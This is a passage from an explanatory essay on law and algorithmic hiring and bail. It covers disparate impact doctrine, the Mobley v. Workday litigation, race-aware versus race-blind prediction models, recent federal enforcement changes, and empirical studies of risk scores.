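New York City's Local Law 144 relies on audits instead. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year and must publish a summary of the results. Mills reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but also that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found fault with the law's enforcement.

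*Mobley v. Workday* shows that plaintiffs may lack the data they need to run the tests. Job applicants are suing Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates, for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to stop them from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company told the court that the plaintiffs' data did not include applicants' ages. It said their expert had therefore not analysed age, and had declined to give an opinion on causation.

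These are one side's arguments, and the judge will not hear them until 9 March 2027. But if Workday has described the data correctly, the plaintiffs' expert cannot yet measure the disparity in the age claim, let alone trace it to a choice of outcome or training data.

The parties also disagree about whom the software scored. Workday says there is no evidence that it scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined the claim. It adds that applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not: rejection or silence. Kleinberg and colleagues concentrate on records of how a firm built its algorithm, but the plaintiffs in *Mobley* first need a more basic record of which applicants the software scored and what recruiters did with the scores.

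Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features using different training data, and that each employer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. A plaintiff may therefore need training records from a developer and hiring records from hundreds of employers.

### When the screener is a language model

Employers can also ask a large language model to assess résumés and interviews. The employer writes the instructions but chooses neither the training data nor the outcome. In the real estate case, the expert could challenge the decision to predict first-year sales, but the developer of a general-purpose language model has usually made no comparable decision about what a good employee is. Jung and colleagues warn that the model's recommendations are not guaranteed to match valid estimates of productivity, and that the model may reward vague ideas of "leadership"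 or "fit" in ways that disadvantage some groups.

An expert with the original instructions and the same version of the model could still change the name on a résumé and run the model again, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with human recruiters. She could repeat this thousands of times. She could also reword the instructions, for example by asking for likely sales instead of "fit", and measure how the gap between groups changed. But she could not retrain the model on different data without the developer's cooperation. To apply Jung and colleagues' method, she would need the employer's records of how its hires performed.

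## Measured trade-offs, and whether an algorithm should see race

To rule on business necessity, a court has to judge how much a practice is worth to the employer. The head of the security firm could offer only his belief that the job required fast runners. With an algorithm, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, the builder can estimate that worth by ranking the same applicants in several ways, each with a different amount of disparate impact, and calculating how each ranking would affect sales or whatever else the firm wants. A judge can then ask how much the firm would lose by reducing the disparity by a given amount.

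They illustrate this with two cases. In the first, choosing one algorithm over another would give the firm workers who are 1% more productive but reduce the number of minority workers hired by 10%. In the second, productivity would rise by 10% and the number of minority workers hired would fall by 1%. Many people would judge the two cases differently, but when managers hire by instinct, nobody can tell which case a firm resembles.

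A hypothetical example shows how much the two cases differ. A firm hires 1,000 people, 200 of them from minorities, and each worker produces about $100,000 of output a year. In the first case, the firm gains about $1 million a year and hires 20 fewer minority workers, a gain of $50,000 for each minority worker not hired. In the second, it gains $10 million and hires two fewer, or $5 million for each.

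Somebody still has to decide how much loss is too much. Kleinberg and colleagues expect this to make many people uncomfortable, because it blurs the line between preventing discrimination and affirmative action. Supporters of affirmative action will give up some output for racial justice, and disparate impact law requires employers to do the same. Kleinberg and colleagues summarize the law's position as "it is worth suffering something, but not too much".

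The estimate can also be wrong. If a firm measures productivity by performance reviews, and its reviewers underrate black workers, the algorithm will overstate how much productivity the firm would lose by hiring more of them. Selective labels make the estimate less certain still, because the firm has no performance data on the applicants it rejected, who may resemble the people a different ranking would select.

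### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Even if an employer shows business necessity, a plaintiff may win under Title VII by pointing to an equally effective practice that lacks the adverse effect and that the employer refused to adopt, as the law firm Littler explains. A plaintiff can rarely show how well a different manager would have chosen. But if she has the trainer and the data, her expert can build an alternative screener and compare it with the employer's on records that neither has used.

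In the first of the paired cases, the alternative is 1% less productive, so the firm would say it is not equally effective. But if the estimate has a margin of error of two percentage points, the firm can't be confident that it would lose anything by switching. Model multiplicity makes it more likely that such an alternative exists. For this reason, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that a reasonable search for one should be part of the employer's own burden of justification.

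### Federal enforcement since April 2025

The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) says the order told agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. Those agencies included the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Littler expected the commission to stop investigating or suing over disparate impact, but noted that an executive order cannot repeal a law passed by Congress.

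On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, went further and told the EEOC that the commission's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional. It reasoned that the guidelines pressed employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. The office accepted disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination" (quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell, *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability*, 2026). This is a strict version of the view that disparate impact law exists to expose hidden motives.

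The opinion would make cases much harder for plaintiffs to win. An employer would have to show only that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores would be presumed to be job-related. The plaintiff would have to prove which specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

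That presumption is in tension with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court rejected general intelligence tests that the company had not tied to the job. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson dispute the whole opinion in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the disparate impact standard is in the text of Title VII, and that the government offers no evidence that the standard forces employers to discriminate. Morenoff (2026) argues instead that Title VII does not prohibit neutral, even-handedly applied policies merely because they affect groups differently. That argument is hard to reconcile with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the disparate impact standard into Title VII.

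Other agencies have followed the administration's line:

- In June 2026, the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- In July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm a group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported.
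- In August, the Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate impact enforcement. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, groups it with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders.
- By October, the health department had issued a final rule eliminating the standard, which KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.

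The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The opinion does not bind courts or amend Title VII, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain available. If courts adopted the opinion's reasoning, the measured trade-off between sales and disparity would matter less, since almost any screener that predicts sales better than chance would serve a valid purpose. But a plaintiff would need access to the algorithm even more than before, because she could hardly prove causation or design an equally effective alternative without it.

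### How leaving out sex can hurt women

How much a firm must give up to reduce a disparity depends on both how it uses an algorithm's predictions and what information the algorithm receives about each person. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that withholding people's race or sex from an algorithm can hurt the group it is meant to protect.

In the paper's example, a firm wants to send its best salespeople to its most lucrative clients, so it predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest rating. An algorithm that isn't given each salesperson's gender has to treat a low rating the same way for everyone.

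To see the effect in numbers, leave past sales aside and suppose there are 100 men and 100 women. Managers give 20 men each rating from 1 to 5. Men rated 1 go on to sell $100,000 each, and each further point adds $10,000, so men average $120,000. Women also average $120,000, but all have a rating of 1. The lowest-rated group therefore contains 100 women and 20 men, and their average sales are:

(100 × $120,000 + 20 × $100,000) ÷ 120 = about $116,700

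| Person | Prediction without sex | Prediction with sex |
|---|---|---|
| Man rated 1 | $116,700 | $100,000 |
| Man rated 2 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Man rated 3 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Man rated 4 | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| Man rated 5 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Woman, always rated 1 | $116,700 | $120,000 |

If the firm has 60 lucrative clients to assign, the algorithm that doesn't use sex as an input gives all of them to men rated 3 or higher. The algorithm that does use sex ignores women's ratings, so women tie with men rated 3. If the firm added past sales back to the data, the algorithm could then pick out the best women.

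Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that using a protected trait will not always help. It helps here because the bias is in a predictor, while later sales measure performance accurately. If managers had also given women the worst clients, women would have sold less, and an algorithm given each person's sex could learn to score women lower because of it.

### The college simulation

The 2019 article tests the idea with data on a national sample of students whom the US Department of Education followed from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. Kleinberg and colleagues used 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended a four-year college. They predicted which students would have a college grade average below 2.75 and simulated a college that admits half of them.

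They compared three models. The race-blind model received no information about race. The pre-processed model used high school grades, test scores and other predictors that had been adjusted so that black and white students had the same averages. The race-aware model received each student's race and could give a test score a different weight for black and white students. For each model, the simulated college ranked black and white applicants on separate lists and varied how far down each list it admitted students.

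With the share of admitted students whose grade average fell below 2.75 held at 14%, the results were:

| Model | Black students as a share of those admitted |
|---|---|
| Race-blind | 7% |
| Pre-processed | 11% |
| Race-aware | 19% |

The race-aware model did better because test scores and other high school measures related to college grades differently for black and white students. The race-blind model placed some black students in the second-riskiest tenth of students for low grades, while the race-aware model correctly placed them in the safest tenth. As a result, the race-blind model rejected some strong black applicants and admitted weaker ones in their place.

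The data are old, and the public version of the survey includes other achievement tests but no SAT or ACT scores. With only 469 black students, estimates of how each predictor works for them are much less certain than for white students. The simulation is also a poor model of an elite college, because it admits half of the sample. Black students are just under 10% of that sample, so on these raw counts a class that is 19% black would include about 96% of them, while a class that is 7% black would include about 35%. The 19% race-aware figure is therefore close to the highest possible, and it doesn't show how much race awareness would help at a college that admits one applicant in ten.

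### After *Students for Fair Admissions*

The article's legal discussion rests on two 2003 Supreme Court decisions about the University of Michigan. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court let the law school consider race as one factor among many to promote diversity. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, it struck down an undergraduate policy that automatically gave extra points to minority applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues were unsure whether an algorithm could lawfully consider race, but thought judges' discomfort with the practice might be a mistake.

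In June 2023, the US Supreme Court held in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure, that the programmes relied on racial stereotypes, and that they had no clear end point. He also reasoned that, because places are limited, favouring some applicants for their race disadvantages others. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, if they tie it to her own character or abilities.

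An algorithm could address the complaint about measurement, because the simulation shows exactly what a college would give up for a more diverse class. But it would not address the objection that one applicant gains at another's expense because of race. The simulation uses separate lists for black and white applicants even with the race-blind model, and such lists would almost certainly be unlawful in admissions today.

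Without using race, a college can still consider some of the context that race was supposed to supply. Kleinberg and colleagues compare two applicants who both score 1,100 on the SAT. One is from an affluent Chicago suburb where the median family income is $145,000, and the other is from a city neighbourhood where it is below $20,000. An algorithm could account for this difference by using income and neighbourhood, but it would miss any difference by race that remained among students from similar neighbourhoods.

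Legal scholars distinguish between using race to build an algorithm and using it to score people. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), published the year before the Harvard decision, Kim argued that some of the ways a designer can take race into account do not discriminate against anyone. A designer might use race to check whether a predictor works equally well for different groups, and drop it if it does not. The finished screener would treat identical applications the same, whatever the applicants' race. Kim thought courts should ask whether a method discriminates at all before demanding the heavy justification they require for affirmative action.

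An earlier employment case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), gives this distinction some support. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern, but it added that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A firm that compares screeners before using any of them is in a better legal position than one that changes the results afterwards, though the Harvard decision did not address either kind of algorithm.

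However, using a protected trait only in training is less useful than also using it in screening. In the sales example, the firm could discover during training that women's ratings were worthless. But without data on applicants' sex, the screener could not ignore women's ratings while keeping men's. The firm would have to drop all the ratings and lose useful information about men.

### Changing the data or changing the cut-off

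Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* (2019) describes a paradox. A decision-maker must ignore the protected trait to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. Removing the trait rarely works, because other variables act as proxies for it. Cofone instead proposes altering the training data so that the sample looks as people believe it would without structural inequality.

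An employer could, for example, adjust old performance records to remove the estimated effect of a hostile workplace on women. The screening algorithm would then learn from the adjusted records without receiving any applicant's sex. But somebody would have to estimate how women would have performed in a better workplace, and an expert for the other side could dispute the estimate. In the college simulation, the pre-processed model, which also uses adjusted data, does better than the race-blind model but worse than the race-aware one. That model adjusts each applicant's grades as well as the training data, so it needs to know her race.

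Three of the 2019 article's authors reached a different answer with the economist Ashesh Rambachan. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, first imagine a public-spirited employer that wants productive workers but also wants to hire more people from a disadvantaged group. They conclude that this second aim should not affect how the employer builds the prediction. Let θ(g, w) be the average outcome for people in group g with characteristics w. The employer should estimate θ as accurately as it can, using group membership if that helps, and then apply a rule of the form:

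Select the applicant if θ(g, w) ≥ c(g)

Here c(g) is a cut-off that can differ between groups. An employer that cares more about equity lowers the cut-off for the disadvantaged group but keeps the same prediction. Rambachan and colleagues argue that this holds even for biased data, provided the data contain some useful information. If reviewers underrate all women by about 5 points, the employer can lower the cut-off for women by 5 points. A single lower cut-off works less well if reviewers are harsher on some women than others, because the ranking among women will be wrong too.

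Rambachan and colleagues call this result "equity irrelevance". It is a powerful argument against discarding information, but American law blocks the remedy it implies. The Harvard decision rules out different cut-offs by race in admissions. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests, which may well include a screener's scores. An employer that can't adjust the cut-off may have to pursue equity through the choice of outcome, predictors or model after all.

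Their second result concerns a regulator overseeing many private firms, some of which want to discriminate. When people make the decisions, letting firms use more characteristics improves their predictions but also gives prejudiced firms more ways to exclude people. The regulator's best response is to adopt rules resembling today's bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact. If every firm must disclose its data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which characteristics predict performance. In the model, it should let firms use any characteristic that does, and discrimination falls to zero.

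This result supports the 2019 article's case for disclosure, but it depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally productive on average, whatever their group, and that the regulator wants only to prevent discrimination, with no further preference for equity. Rambachan, Kleinberg and the same two colleagues accept in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the equity irrelevance results may not apply everywhere, partly because many organisations have no precise definition of the outcome they want.

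### Disparate benefit and the New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues think the largest gains for disadvantaged groups may come from better predictions, without adjusting for race. They call this "disparate benefit". For example, a landlord who cannot tell which tenants will pay may ask everyone for the first and last month's rent in advance. This is a minor inconvenience for a rich tenant but may leave a poor one homeless. Better predictions could let the landlord drop the requirement for most people.

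The paper's main evidence comes from a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two other researchers. State law required judges to base release decisions on the risk that a defendant would miss a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm on five years of cases to predict this risk from age, current offence and criminal record. They found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to the defendant's record. As a result, judges jailed many low-risk defendants and released high-risk ones. By jailing people in order of predicted risk, the city could have jailed 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

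A 42% reduction in jailing would mean about 21,000 fewer people jailed each year in a city that jails about 50,000. Black and Hispanic defendants account for nearly 90% of jail spells, so they would gain most. But a large benefit for a group does not necessarily reduce the disparity. If the reduction applied equally to everyone, about 19,000 of the 21,000 people spared jail would be black or Hispanic, and so would about 90% of those still jailed.

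The 42% figure is also an estimate. The researchers had to infer whether jailed defendants would have come to court from similar defendants whom judges had released, and they used differences between strict and lenient judges to check their conclusions. Prejudice among judges could also distort the data. In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Rambachan and colleagues point out that if judges release black defendants only when they pose very little risk, those released will have better records of coming to court than released white defendants. An algorithm that learns from these records could then favour black defendants.

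The simulation also assumes that the algorithm decides, but in practice courts usually give the score to a judge. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges received risk scores to help them sentence people convicted of felonies. They found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

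Age was part of the explanation. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, so they received higher scores, but judges were often lenient towards them because they considered young people less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have mistaken such differences in goals for prediction errors. This objection is weaker in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court. But judges there may still have cared about other things, and age was one of the algorithm's predictors.

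The Virginia study covers sentencing by judges who could ignore the score, so it doesn't refute the estimate of what an algorithm could achieve if judges followed it. It does make a 42% reduction unlikely when judges are given a score and left to decide for themselves. The study partly supports the 2019 article's reply that good records would at least reveal each override, since Stevenson and Doleac could compare sentences with scores and find the leniency towards the young. An investigator could look for leniency towards white defendants in the same way, but would still have to work out why each judge had departed from the score.
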